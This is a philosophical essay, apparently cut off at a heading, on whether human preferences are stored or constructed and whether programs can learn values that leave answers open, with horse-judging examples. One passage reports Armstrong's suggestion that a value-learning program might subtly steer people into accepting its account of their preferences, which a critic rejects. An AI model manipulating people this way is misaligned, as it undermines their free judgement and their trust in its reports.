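Query theory, proposed by Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan in 2007, explains in more detail how people construct a value. According to the theory, a person silently asks herself a series of questions, such as what is good about keeping a thing and what is good about having the money instead. Recalling answers to the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second, so the first question supplies more of the reasons and has more influence on the price.

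Johnson and his colleagues tested this with coffee mugs. They gave some people a mug that they could later sell, and offered others a choice between a mug and various sums of money. Owners in such experiments usually demand about twice as much money as the others do, even though both groups are choosing between the same mug and the same money. When people recorded their thoughts while deciding, owners tended to think first of reasons to have the mug, and the others first of reasons to have the money. In a further experiment, the researchers told people which kind of reason to list first. The price gap disappeared when each group had to start with the kind that usually came second.

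If people had looked up a stored price for the mug, the order of their thoughts shouldn't have mattered. But their reasons came from memory, so they had evidently stored something, such as a dislike of clutter or a need for another mug. A horse judge may likewise store opinions about legs and balance without storing a score for this mare. He might reach 5 if he started with her faults and 8 if he started with her virtues. A trained judge could construct very steady scores if he always examined horses in the order the manuals teach.

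### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. According to Wu, people caught only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness.

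Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people doing the sort of work that supplies training data for chatbots. Each person read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of the choices, they wrote down their reasons on a page that was supposed to show the answer they had picked, but four of the ten pages showed the other answer. People pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 never did.

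One participant had picked an answer about how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The next page showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this rival answer as specific and accurate.

Wu concludes that people construct preferences while giving them, but the reasons they wrote suggest that many had kept track of their original judgement. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons fitted the answer the person had originally chosen. In 42 they fitted the answer swapped in for it, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. These figures are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, although Wu reports a manual check. Some people may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet, since nine who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire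 afterwards.

A person can also have a reason for picking an answer and later forget which one they picked. If a judge placed the mare above the gelding, then signed a results sheet without noticing that a clerk had swapped their names, we would think him careless, but we wouldn't conclude that his placing was arbitrary. The chatbot answers were unfamiliar, and many of the choices were probably close, since Wu's participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time. For moral and political opinions, which matter more to people, Wu cites detection rates of 33 to 50 per cent.

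Wu's tests of language models support this distinction between noticing a swap and having a preference. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time. But each model's original choice and reasons were still in the conversation, where it could process them again. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Much of the models' resistance to the false reports seems to have come from having their reasons on record.

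Better evidence for construction comes from a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, which Wu cites, in which swaps affected people's later choices between faces. Believing that they had chosen a face seems to have made people like it more. But a person could still have had a stored value and revised it based on false evidence about her own taste.

People missed 91 per cent of the swaps, but this doesn't mean that 91 per cent of their choices were worthless as training data, because Wu made each swap after the person had chosen, and ordinary data collection involves no such swaps. To find out how much unreliable choices would matter, Wu separately trained reward models on a large set of recorded preferences after randomly reversing some of them. With 10 per cent reversed, the smaller of two models predicted preferences in the test data only 0.9 percentage points less accurately. With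 half reversed, the choices contained no information about which answer people preferred, yet the model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the answers (a rank correlation of 0.39). A developer who saw only those scores might think that people consistently preferred long answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues place people's responses on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about what a person prefers, to genuine preferences. They argue that developers should find out where responses fall on this spectrum before deciding how to combine them. That seems better than asking whether preferences in general are real, because the same person may have a firm view of one pair of answers and no view of the next.

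### Is there anything underneath?

The psychologist Nick Chater takes a much more sweeping view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), arguing that people have no hidden store of beliefs, desires and values beneath their conscious thoughts. He argues that the brain improvises each answer so fluently that we think we are retrieving it. Chater compares this to eyesight. The eye picks up fine detail from only a small area at a time, but people find detail wherever they look, so they think they see the whole room sharply and in full colour at once. On this view, the judge likewise finds a score for the mare whenever he looks for one, so he assumes it was there all along.

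Chater has to explain why people are often consistent, as the cattle judges were when they scored the same photographs twice. He says each improvisation draws on memories of earlier ones, so a person builds up precedents and tends to follow them. A critic can reply that this brings back much of what Chater denied. If the judge's precedents reliably lead him to give the mare a 5, then something stable in him determines his score, whether we call it a value or a habit.

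Critics can also object that few people have thought about identical stockings, strangers' faces or free mugs before, so it isn't surprising that they make up their minds on the spot. The higher detection rates for moral and political opinions support this objection. But people still missed at least half of those swaps, so caring about a subject evidently doesn't guarantee a firm opinion on every question about it.

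### Monkeys, juice and a single scale

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, seemed to represent value. The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much the monkeys valued each juice. For example, if a monkey was equally likely to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape was worth three of apple.

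*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes three groups of cells that researchers found in experiments of this kind. One group fired according to the value of a particular juice on offer, another according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and the third according to which juice it chose. Together, these could be the inputs and outputs of a circuit that compares values. Electrically stimulating the area could also bias the monkeys' choices, which suggests that the cells do more than register a decision made elsewhere.

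Brain scans suggest that people value very different things on a common scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews studies in which activity in the same few regions tracked the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In one study, activity in part of these regions tracked the rate at which people would trade money for a look at an attractive face. If the brain can put faces and money on one scale, it could perhaps do the same with a mare's legs and her balance.

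Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute values on a common scale, at least by default. An animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, or follow a rule of thumb, without giving every option a number. Because researchers infer value from choices, a neuron that responds to something else closely tied to choice, such as attention, could appear to represent value. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* adds that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex often don't seem to encode value separately from other information.

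Shutting down parts of the brain has not resolved the dispute. According to that paper's title, shutting down the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect choices, but in the mouse study, shutting down a related area disrupted them. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of such experiments as conflicting. It also lists several other regions that contain signals of value, so an animal might still choose normally with one of them shut down.

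The cells that respond to the value of an offer also adjust to the range of offers, much as judges adjust to the class in range–frequency theory. Suppose a monkey is first offered up to two drops of a juice, and later up to ten. Two drops might at first bring a cell close to its highest firing rate, but later raise its rate only a fifth as much. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences between juices don't change with the range, though they should if the brain compared these rates without correction. A monkey can therefore have a steady order of preference even though its cells' responses to the same juice change.

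But Padoa-Schioppa could be right about the single scale without the judge having a stored score. The cells respond while the monkey is deciding, and the monkey may be working out the value afresh. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, neurons that respond to the smell of a particular juice respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, so at least some of the value depends on the animal's state at the time. If Hayden and Niv are right instead, the judge might have no number for the mare in his head but still have a settled habit of placing her above the gelding.

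### Two coffee tasters

The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have worked for Maxwell House for about six years. Both used to love the company's coffee but no longer like it. Chase says the coffee tastes the same to him as ever, but his standards have changed. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee tastes different.

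Either could be mistaken. Chase's sense of taste may have drifted too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may remember the old flavour as better than it was. Dennett allows that tests could help. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee in two sips a few minutes apart, we shouldn't trust him about how it tasted six years ago. But everything a taster says or does about the coffee depends on both the flavour and his standards, so tests of his behaviour may not be able to tell a small change in one from a small change in the other.

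Suppose a horse judge's score is the impression a horse makes on him, minus a number for how demanding he is. In spring he gives photographs of a mare 9 − 1 = 8. In autumn he gives the same photographs a 5, which could be 6 − 1 or 9 − 4. If he has marked down only the heavily muscled horses, he may have changed his mind about muscle. If all his scores have fallen by three points, we can't tell from the scores whether he has become more demanding or every horse now looks worse to him.

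There may still be a fact about what changed. Nobody knows how many horses crossed London Bridge on a particular day in 1850, but there was a number. But Dennett also argues that even a full account of the taster's nervous system might leave the question open, because it might not show where tasting stops and judging begins. He gives the example of an experienced beer drinker who says that if beer still tasted as it did at the first sip, he would never have kept drinking it. Dennett thinks our ordinary idea of a taste is too confused to settle whether the drinker has come to like the old taste or now experiences a new one.

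If he is right, "same taste, new standards" and "new taste, same standards" may sometimes describe the same condition. But the argument assumes that a difference no evidence could ever reveal is not a real difference, and many philosophers reject that assumption. The argument also doesn't cover cases where evidence clearly favors one description. If a doctor found that Sanborn's taste buds were badly damaged, for example, that would be good evidence for his story.

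Chase and Sanborn both dislike the coffee now, and Dennett doesn't question that, whatever we decide about flavours and standards. So a judge may have a definite overall score for the mare even if there is no definite way to divide it between how she looks to him and what he demands. The division would still matter to a developer who has six years of the judge's scores. If his standards have changed, the early scores are out of date, but if his eyesight has got worse, they may be the best record of his standards.

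### Answers that could not all have been ready

Physicists have their own version of the question of whether an answer exists before anyone asks for it, and some psychologists have borrowed their tests. The simplest test needs three yes/no questions. Suppose we ask a judge whether the mare's legs, balance and movement are good, but only about two of them at a time. Whichever two we pick, he says yes to one and no to the other.

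No fixed set of three answers can produce this, because with only two possible answers, at least two of the three must be the same. If he has a yes ready for her legs, he needs a no for her balance, and therefore a yes for her movement. But his answers for legs and movement also need to differ.

The argument also rules out a judge who makes up three new answers every morning, before he hears which two we want. Any set of three answers gives opposite answers for at most two of the three pairs, so the rates of opposite answers for the pairs can add up to no more than 200 per cent. If each pair produced opposite answers 70 per cent of the time, the total would be 210 per cent, and he could not have prepared his answers in advance.

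But the judge may simply like to follow every compliment with a criticism, so that his first answer decides his second. This kind of direct influence spoiled earlier experiments. In one, Diederik Aerts and colleagues asked people to choose an animal and a sound to go with it. People chose a tiger over a cat 86 per cent of the time when the sounds were a growl and a whinny, but only 23 per cent of the time when they were a snort and a meow. They were obviously choosing the animal to suit the sounds.

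In *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) designed an experiment that allows for such influence. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave them a summary of four characters in Hans Christian Andersen's story. Gerda is beautiful and kind, the Troll is unattractive and evil, the Snow Queen is beautiful and evil, and the Old Finn Woman is unattractive and kind. Each person was in one of four groups and had to choose one of two characters and one of two descriptions, so that the description fit the character in the story. The percentages below are for the 1,652 people whose choices matched.

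| Group | Character chosen | Description chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gerda 88.7%, Troll 11.3% | Beautiful 88.7%, unattractive 11.3% |
| 2 | Gerda 84.1%, Troll 15.9% | Kind 84.1%, evil 15.9% |
| 3 | Snow Queen 83.7%, Old Finn Woman 16.3% | Beautiful 83.7%, unattractive 16.3% |
| 4 | Snow Queen 62.6%, Old Finn Woman 37.4% | Kind 37.4%, evil 62.6% |

A person might have one answer ready for each of the four choices, whichever group she joins. If she has Gerda ready, she needs "beautiful" to match the story in group 1, so she needs the Snow Queen in group 3 and "evil" in group 4. But in group 2 she needs "kind" to go with Gerda. Starting from the Troll leads to a similar clash. To match the story in every group, each person would have to change at least one answer between groups, so 100 people would make at least 100 changes.

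Cervantes and Dzhafarov then calculate how much change direct influence would explain. The share choosing "kind" fell from 84.1 per cent in group 2 to 37.4 per cent in group 4, so at least 46.7 people in every 100 would have to change that answer. The same calculation gives 4.6 for Gerda or the Troll, 21.1 for the Snow Queen or the Old Finn Woman, and 5.0 for "beautiful" or "unattractive". These add up to about 77 changes, but the story requires at least 100. The other 23 or so must have cancelled out in the totals, for example because some people switched from "kind" to "evil" while others switched the other way. Cervantes and Dzhafarov call this remainder contextuality.

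Cervantes and Dzhafarov found a smaller remainder when they also counted the people whose choices broke the rules. The instructions did not guarantee a remainder. If the shares had shifted between groups by 100 points or more in total, direct influence could have explained everything, even if every answer had followed the story. They calculate that this would happen in about two thirds of cases if the shares were random.

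None of this shows that people lacked definite opinions about the characters. Someone who knew that Gerda is kind and the Snow Queen is evil would have to answer this way. She can't answer "Kind or evil?" until she knows which character it describes, so the question changes between groups. Cervantes and Dzhafarov accept that its meaning depends on the characters offered. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) acknowledges another possible criticism, that choosing a character and choosing a characteristic are too different to pair.

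"Direct influence" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only influence that changes the totals. The judge who follows every compliment with a criticism might praise the mare's legs exactly half the time, whichever other part we ask about. If the same is true of her balance and movement, the totals never change. The method would then attribute his whole habit to contextuality, even though his first answer causes his second.

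The test can help a developer decide whether a program needs to know which questions were asked together. If a judge's answers fail the test, the program does need to know this, because it cannot reproduce them by storing one answer for each question. If they pass, storing one answer for each question might work, but the judge may still have made up every answer on the spot, since passing shows only that he could have had them ready.

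## Can the judge's own standards leave the answer open?

A judge with none of the weaknesses described so far could still lack a definite score for the mare, because his standards may not fix exactly how much each quality counts. This could happen even if he never got tired, wasn't affected by the other horses in the class, gave the same answer every time, and knew everything about each horse's build, movement and temperament.

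"Good riding horse" is vague in this way. The judge may be certain that movement and temperament both matter. He can rule out both a tenth of a point and ten points as the amount of movement that would make up for one lost point of temperament, but he may have no reason to say 1.2 rather than 1.3. Looking at the horses for longer won't help, since he already knows all about them.

### Two horses and a small improvement

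Suppose the mare moves beautifully but is nervous, and a grey gelding moves plainly but is calm. The judge compares them as riding horses and finds that neither is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang gave the name "small improvement argument" to a way of testing whether this means they are equally good. In this case, the test is to train the gelding for a few weeks until he stops fidgeting when a rider mounts, then have the judge compare the horses again.

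1. Neither the mare nor the untrained gelding is better than the other.
2. The trained gelding is better than the untrained gelding.
3. The trained gelding is still not better than the mare.
4. If the mare and the untrained gelding were equally good, anything better than him would also be better than her. The trained gelding would then be better than the mare, which contradicts step 3.
5. So the mare and the untrained gelding are not equally good, and neither is better than the other.

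No set of scores, one for each horse, can fit these judgements. If the mare gets 7, the untrained gelding must also get 7, because neither is better. The trained gelding must then get more than 7, which puts him above the mare. A judge who used only whole numbers could give all three a 7, but those scores would not show that the gelding improved with training.

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) adds that the improvement must be large enough for the judge to be sure of it and must matter to the comparison he is making. A free saddle, for example, would make the gelding a better purchase but not a better riding horse. The improvement can't be too large either, since a gelding with a perfect temperament might well be better than the mare.

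According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, similar arguments about preferences go back to the 1950s. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Chang also cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make judgements of this kind. Philosophers disagree mainly about how to explain them.

### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown?

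Joseph Raz accepts the judgements as correct. In his example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. This is plausible if the careers, like a fine trot and a calm nature, offer different kinds of good that have no common measure.

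But different kinds of good can often be compared. A superb mover with a slightly nervous temperament is plainly a better riding horse than a placid one that can barely trot. Chang also argues that people can't choose rationally between incomparable things, because they have no overall conclusion to act on. Yet a judge who places one of two very different horses first usually thinks he is still exercising judgement. Raz replies that if there are good reasons for each option, choosing either is reasonable.

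Chang's own explanation is parity. Two items are on a par if they are comparable, neither is better, and they are not equally good. On her account, if the mare is better than the gelding, the difference between them favours the mare; if they are equally good, the difference is zero; and if they are on a par, there is a difference but it favours neither. Her example is two essays that both deserve a B, where neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

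Chang's main argument for parity uses a chain of small changes. It starts with a gelding who moves just like the grey but is so bad-tempered that the mare is clearly better, which means the two are comparable. His temper then improves in tiny steps until he is as calm as the grey. Chang thinks a small change in one quality can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the mare and the grey must be comparable too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

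Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". One could similarly argue that losing a single hair never makes a man bald, and conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald. Small steps can add up to a change even if no single step seems to make one. Chang replies that "comparable" is not vague, but Elson thinks this defence fails. If Elson is right, the chain doesn't establish parity, although the horses might still be on a par.

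John Broome argues that the judgements involve nothing more than vagueness. On this view, the mare and the gelding are a borderline case of "better", so it is neither true nor false that she is better than he is. There are many acceptable ways to make "better" exact, and each would put one horse ahead or make them tie, but they give different results. This undermines step 3 of the argument, because it would be unsettled, rather than false, that the trained gelding is better than the mare. Espinoza likewise claims in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

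The vagueness view needs few new assumptions, since nearly everyone already accepts that words like "better" have borderline cases. Broome has also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relied on the principle that if it is false that the gelding is better than the mare, but not false that the mare is better than the gelding, then the mare is better. Other philosophers have found counterexamples to this principle. *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, sets out a formal model that allows for both vagueness and incomparability, so some pairs of horses could be incomparable and others borderline.

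Chang objects that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding whether to call the man bald, but that deciding to call the mare "better" doesn't settle whether she is better. If a breed society announced that the mare counted as better, the judge could still wonder whether she was. A defender of vagueness can answer that the judge is still using "better" in its ordinary, vague sense, which the announcement didn't change. Chang's objection seems stronger for careers than for horses, because show societies decide some of the standards for a good horse.

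The epistemic view is that one horse is better, or they are exactly equal, but the judge doesn't know which. He knows everything about the horses, but not exactly how much weight each quality has under his own standards. This explains why a small improvement to one horse doesn't settle the comparison. If two distant hills look about the same height, adding a foot of soil to one won't make it obvious which is higher, even though that hill is higher than it was. The judge can also compare the gelding with his former self more easily than with a very different horse.

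Chang's counterexample is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. You may find that neither tastes better, and that adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. Chang thinks you have authority over which tastes better to you, so there is nothing left for you to find out. The choice-blindness experiments give some reason for caution about that authority, although failing to notice a swap is different from being wrong about how something tastes.

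The epistemic view has a harder problem explaining what would make the hidden ranking true. Each hill has a height whether or not anyone measures it, but if the judge's standards supposedly give movement 53 per cent of the weight, something about him has to make it 53 rather than 54. His past decisions and his reactions to imaginary horses might narrow the range, but they could easily fit both figures.

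For horse judging, vagueness seems the simplest of these explanations, because everyone agrees that "good riding horse" is vague. Which view is right matters to a developer mainly because, on the epistemic view, the judge has a definite answer and better questions might bring the developer closer to it. On the other views, there may be no such answer.

### A set of weightings

An open answer can still have an exact mathematical description. Suppose the judge gives the mare 9 for movement and 5 for temperament, and gives the untrained gelding 6 and 8. Training raises the gelding's temperament to 8.5. A horse's overall score is

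w × movement + (1 − w) × temperament

where w is the weight on movement. The judge considers any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable, and no others. These are the admissible weightings.

| Weight on movement | Mare | Untrained gelding | Trained gelding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.25 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

We now say that one horse is better than another only if it scores higher at every admissible weighting, and that two horses are equally good only if they tie at every one. The trained gelding is better than the untrained gelding because he scores higher at every weighting. But the mare scores higher than both versions of him at a weight of 0.6 and lower than both at 0.4, so she is neither better nor worse than either. These are the same judgements that no single set of scores could fit.

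Many comparisons still have definite answers. A horse with 6 for movement and 5 for temperament would be worse than both the mare and the gelding at every weighting. The method also shows that the gelding would need a temperament score above 9.5 to beat the mare at every weighting.

At the middle weighting of 0.5, the mare and the untrained gelding tie at 7, and the trained gelding scores 7.25. A program that used only this weighting would therefore report that the trained gelding was better than the mare, which the judge denies.

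Storing a range of scores for each horse would also lose information. The untrained gelding's scores run from 6.8 to 7.2 and the trained gelding's from 7.0 to 7.5. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show that training made him better. We can see that only by comparing the two scores at the same weighting. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues that ranges of this kind can't represent parity. Rabinowicz notes that a more complex representation, such as a list of numbers for each item, might still be possible.

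The same set of weightings can fit several rival explanations. If Broome is right, each weighting is one way of making "good riding horse" exact. On the epistemic view, one weighting is correct but the judge doesn't know which. Rabinowicz, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines one item as better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and two items as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each weighting then stands for a preference that a reasonable judge could have. A program that learned the set would not have to settle which interpretation was right.

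The exact limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are an idealisation, though. A judge who can't say exactly how much movement counts probably can't say exactly where the reasonable weights end either. He might reject 0.2 without hesitation but be unsure about 0.39. The set still describes his standards better than a single weight, which would be much more precise than they are.

### Swaps and raffles

A set of weightings can also give definite answers about combinations of choices, even when the individual choices are open. Suppose the owner of the trained gelding swaps him for the mare, then swaps the mare for another gelding just like the grey before training. Neither swap gives her a horse that is worse at every weighting, but she ends up with a gelding that is worse than the one she started with.

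Broome thinks that vagueness explains her mistake particularly well. The first swap was a loss at a weight of 0.4, from 7.5 to 6.6, and the second was a loss at 0.6, from 7.4 to 6.8. At least one of the swaps is a loss under every admissible weighting, though which one depends on the weighting. A program that advised her on each swap separately would miss this unless it also checked where the swaps led.

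Caspar Hare has a related puzzle about risk, which we can turn into a choice between two raffles. A coin toss decides the prize in each.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle A | Trained gelding | Trained mare |
| Raffle B | Untrained mare | Untrained gelding |

Suppose training raises the mare's temperament only from 5 to 5.5. If the coin lands heads, the prize in raffle A is not better than the prize in raffle B, because the trained gelding is not better than the untrained mare. The same is true for tails. But raffle A guarantees a trained horse, and Hare argues that this is enough reason to choose it.

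His judgement matches the weightings, since raffle A's prizes have the higher average at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, the prizes average 7.2 in raffle A and 6.9 in raffle B. At 0.6, they average 7.3 and 7.1. A program that stored only the judge's verdict on each pair of horses could not work out which raffle comes out ahead.

### Can a program learn an open answer?

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can't resolve choices between items that are on a par. Goodman says every machine-learning program needs an objective function, which reduces success to a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Items on a par don't fit this pattern, so no objective function can represent them.

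Goodman applies this to inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell has proposed as a way for machines to learn human values. Armstrong and Mindermann objected that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the right reward function. Goodman thinks a person's preferences may not be determined until she chooses, in which case there is no right reward function to identify.

The small-improvement argument supports part of this, because a reward model that gives each horse one score can't reproduce the judge's verdicts on the mare and the two versions of the gelding. But Goodman confuses the number that a program minimises in training with the value it assigns to a horse. A developer can train a program to predict whether the judge will answer "the mare", "the gelding" or "neither is better". Training still minimises one number, such as log loss, but that number measures how badly the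 program predicts his answers, not how good the horses are.

A program could also learn the set of weightings. The developer could describe imaginary geldings to the judge, all with 6 for movement. Suppose the judge says that a gelding with 9.6 for temperament is better than the mare, but one with 9.4 is not. The highest admissible weight on movement is then between about 0.595 and 0.605, because a gelding has to win even at the weighting that favours the mare most. The developer could find the lowest weight by varying the mare's temperament. If the judge says the mare beats the untrained gelding with 6.1 for temperament but not with 5.9, the lowest weight is between about 0.39 and 0.41.

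This works only if the judge is allowed to say that neither horse is better, and if he can answer reliably. Real horses have far more than two qualities, so the developer would need to ask many more questions. The usual record of forced choices may not contain this information. If the judge always picks the mare when he thinks neither horse is better, his choices will look like those of someone who gives extra weight to movement.

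Goodman also cites evidence, including work by Lichtenstein and Slovic, that people construct preferences when asked. This evidence counts against a simple reward function, but it is not evidence of parity, which would remain even if a person made no mistakes. A person can construct inconsistent answers to a question that her standards settle, for example by misreading the odds of a bet.

Goodman's more lasting point is that people should settle an open choice. His example is a company that wants a program to recommend job candidates fairly. Researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness for such programs, and in most cases a program can't satisfy them all. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before they can build it into the program. A program that learned the whole set could show the company that the choice was open, and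 might predict what the company would choose, but neither ability would give it the authority to choose for the company.

### Settling values by choice

Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion without relying on parity. He thinks that many of people's values are underdetermined, that somebody has to choose how to fill in what they leave open, and that more than one method can be acceptable. Making a person's values exact therefore involves further value judgements.

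Armstrong has also sketched how a program might do it. The program would start from the comparisons a person makes in her own thinking, as when she judges that an action was foolish or that one outcome would be nicer than another. Many of these conflict, for example when she wants to be both generous and rich. The program would give more weight to stronger preferences, take account of her views about which preferences she ought to have, and combine everything into one utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Armstrong aims for an adequate result because he doesn't believe a perfect one exists.

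The result can depend on how the program combines preferences. One of Armstrong's methods adds them up, while another, which he calls a smooth minimum, gives a total that depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. If we add the mare's and gelding's marks with equal weights, the horses tie at 7. If we take only each horse's lowest mark, the untrained gelding wins by 6 to 5. Both are reasonable ways to judge a riding horse, and a judge who has never thought about the difference may have no view on which to use.

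Some critics object that the proposal assumes there are no moral truths beyond what people value. If such truths exist, a program that carefully combined everyone's mistaken values could produce a terrible result. Armstrong says he would defer to a moral theory backed by compelling reasons, but he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will find one.

Another objection is that there may be no good reason to force everything into one utility function. A person might prefer to leave some questions open, and her views about her own values might not support a single ranking. Armstrong answers that a utility function is more stable and easier to extend to new situations. This practical advantage has to be weighed against replacing an open answer with one the person never gave.

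People might also reject the result. Armstrong expects that many would object if a program told them what their true preferences were, and he has suggested that the program might subtly steer them towards accepting the result. A critic replied that people should be free to change it, and would trust the program less if they discovered the steering. The critic seems right, especially given Armstrong's concern that underdetermined values are easy to manipulate. If a person accepts a ranking only because the program persuaded her to, her acceptance is poor evidence that the ranking was hers.

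The same problem remains if we ask what a person would conclude after long, careful reflection, because there are many ways to reflect and they may lead to different conclusions. For example, a horse judge might come to care more about temperament after a year of riding difficult horses, but more about movement after a year of watching dressage.

### Which horse would he rather ride?

A horse show needs a winner, so the judge can't leave the answer open. In The Chronicle of the Horse's *The Open Numerical System Is More Than Just Numbers*, a hunter judge explains how he scores horses out of 100. He considers a horse's quality first. A beautiful jumper and elegant mover can score in the 90s, while a good one who jumps a faultless round will probably get 88 or 89. When two horses are very close or tied, he gives the better score to the one he would rather ride.

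If the judge gives one horse 86 and the other 85, the score sheet doesn't show whether the first horse jumped better or the judge just preferred riding her. A program trained on the scores would treat the difference the same way in either case.

Raz and Chang disagree about this kind of tie-break. Raz thinks that when a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, wanting the pear doesn't make it the better dessert but can make it reasonable to choose. Chang replies that if the wish for a pear was relevant, the person should have counted it when she first compared the fruit, and if it wasn't, she is now answering a different question. Likewise, the hunter judge may be counting rideability twice, or he may have switched from asking which horse is the better hunter to asking which he would rather ride. The switch does no harm if everyone knows the rule for ties, but a developer who wanted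 only the judge's opinion of the horses' merit would need to know when he had used that rule.

The choice may also change his standards. Chang distinguishes between committing to an option and drifting into it. If the judge commits to rideability, he makes it part of what he stands for and gives himself a new reason to favour horses that are pleasant to ride, which may affect his later judgements. If he drifts, he fills in the same score sheet without adopting that reason.

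A tie-break can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the class also includes a bay gelding who is just like the untrained grey, except that his springier trot earns him 6.5 for movement instead of 6. The bay is better than the grey at every weighting, but there is no winner between either gelding and the mare. A springy trot can be hard to sit on, though. If the judge would rather ride the grey than the mare, and the mare than the bay, he would place the bay above the grey on merit, but use the tie-break to place the grey above the mare and the mare above the bay.

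He could make the same three choices every time. A reward model trained on them would give all three horses the same score, although he thinks the bay is definitely better than the grey. To rank the whole class, he would have to overrule one of his two tie-breaks, and his standards don't determine which.

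## Can a program learn a judgement whose rules nobody can state?

A judgement can have a definite answer, and a program might be able to make it, even if nobody can state the rule behind it. Few judges can write down the rule they follow. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same, and there is still a right answer about which person is the friend. Similarly, a horse judge might give the mare 5 every time, whatever the class, and reject every other score, without being able to explain how he decides.

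A rule that anyone can state may also fail to give an answer. *Making Judgments*, a 1980 paper by Berliner, a computer scientist who wrote game-playing programs, considers the rule that one person is happier than another if he is better off in most categories. John has more friends than Fred, but Fred has more money. If those are the only categories, they tie, and a program that applied the rule perfectly still couldn't determine who is happier.

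### Four arguments against stated rules

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was the cyclist, who keeps his balance by steering towards the side he is falling to. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve needed is inversely proportional to the square of the bicycle's speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and memorising it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought that connoisseurs, such as wine tasters, can pass on their skill only by example. His argument is about what people can put into words, so a skill that nobody can explain may still follow a rule, as cycling does.

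The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart doubted that experts follow rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that beginners use rules, such as adding up the values of the chess pieces, but experts respond directly to a situation because it resembles others they have met. An expert asked for his rules will recall the ones he learned as a beginner, so a program built from them will perform like a beginner. The brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. This suggests that he wasn't consciously working through rules, but he could still have been following some unconsciously, as people seem to do with grammar.

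John McDowell argued in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason* that nobody can reduce virtue to a code. However carefully a kind person wrote down what kindness requires, she would meet cases where following the code mechanically would strike her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind. McDowell still believed there are correct answers, because he thought a kind person sees what a situation requires.

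Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

Energy, for example, makes a calm mare more pleasant to ride but a nervous one harder to control. The judge is asking the same question about both mares, how good each is as a riding horse.

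This doesn't rule out a more complicated rule, such as "energy counts for a horse if she is calm and against her if she isn't." Dancy thinks there may be no end to such conditions. For example, energy might count against a calm mare with a sore leg, because she would keep trotting on it.

### Learning from examples instead

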